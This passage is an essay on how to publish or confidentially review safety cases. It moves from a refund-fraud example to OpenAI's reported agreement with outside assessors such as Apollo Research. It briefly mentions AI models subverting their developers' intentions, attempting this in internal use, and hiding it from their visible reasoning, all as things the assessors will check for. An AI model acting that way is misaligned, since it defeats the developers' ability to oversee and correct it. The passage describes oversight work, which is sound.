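Attackers can also use a good case as a guide. A fraudster who read the full refund case would learn to keep requests below $50, to wait for the start of the month and to expect tired employees later in the year. Developers guarding model weights have much more to lose, so they can reasonably withhold parts of their case.

Secrecy has limits as a defence, though. Cryptographers have long assumed that attackers will learn how a system works, and try to keep only the key secret. By that standard, the monthly cap is a strong control, because it holds even against a fraudster who knows the figure. A filter that looks for certain phrases is weaker, because anyone who learns the phrases can avoid them. If a control works only while attackers don't know about it, the case should list that secrecy as an assumption.

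Full publication gives the most people a chance to find mistakes, but a company may respond by leaving its most embarrassing doubts out of the document. In a confidential review, an expert who signs a secrecy agreement can read the thresholds, the failed tests and the remaining doubts, and may repeat some attacks. Customers then have to trust the expert, and the Nimrod's independent adviser shows that this trust can be misplaced. A published summary with an outside opinion is a compromise between the two, and its value depends on the reviewer's terms.

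OpenAI agreed to such terms in November 2026 with four assessors, including Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers. thezvi quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. They will assess whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, whether strong tests bring out such behaviour, whether models have attempted it in internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. The last question is important because finding no attempts is weak evidence if an attempt would leave no trace.

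OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. These terms would have helped readers of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, who couldn't tell how much its redacted caveats mattered. The blogger welcomed the agreements but considered them weaker than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised in September.

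Reviewers also need time to return and check that the problems they found have been fixed. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, October 2026) reported that two outside organisations had found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems but had not verified the company's fixes.

The support company could publish its claim, the scope, the list of threats, the two payment routes and a general description of the remaining doubt. It could share the exact limits and the dates of its staff tests only with a reviewer. The reviewer should state in the published opinion who paid for it, which documents and systems they saw, which tests they repeated, and whether the company accepted any doubt that seemed too large.
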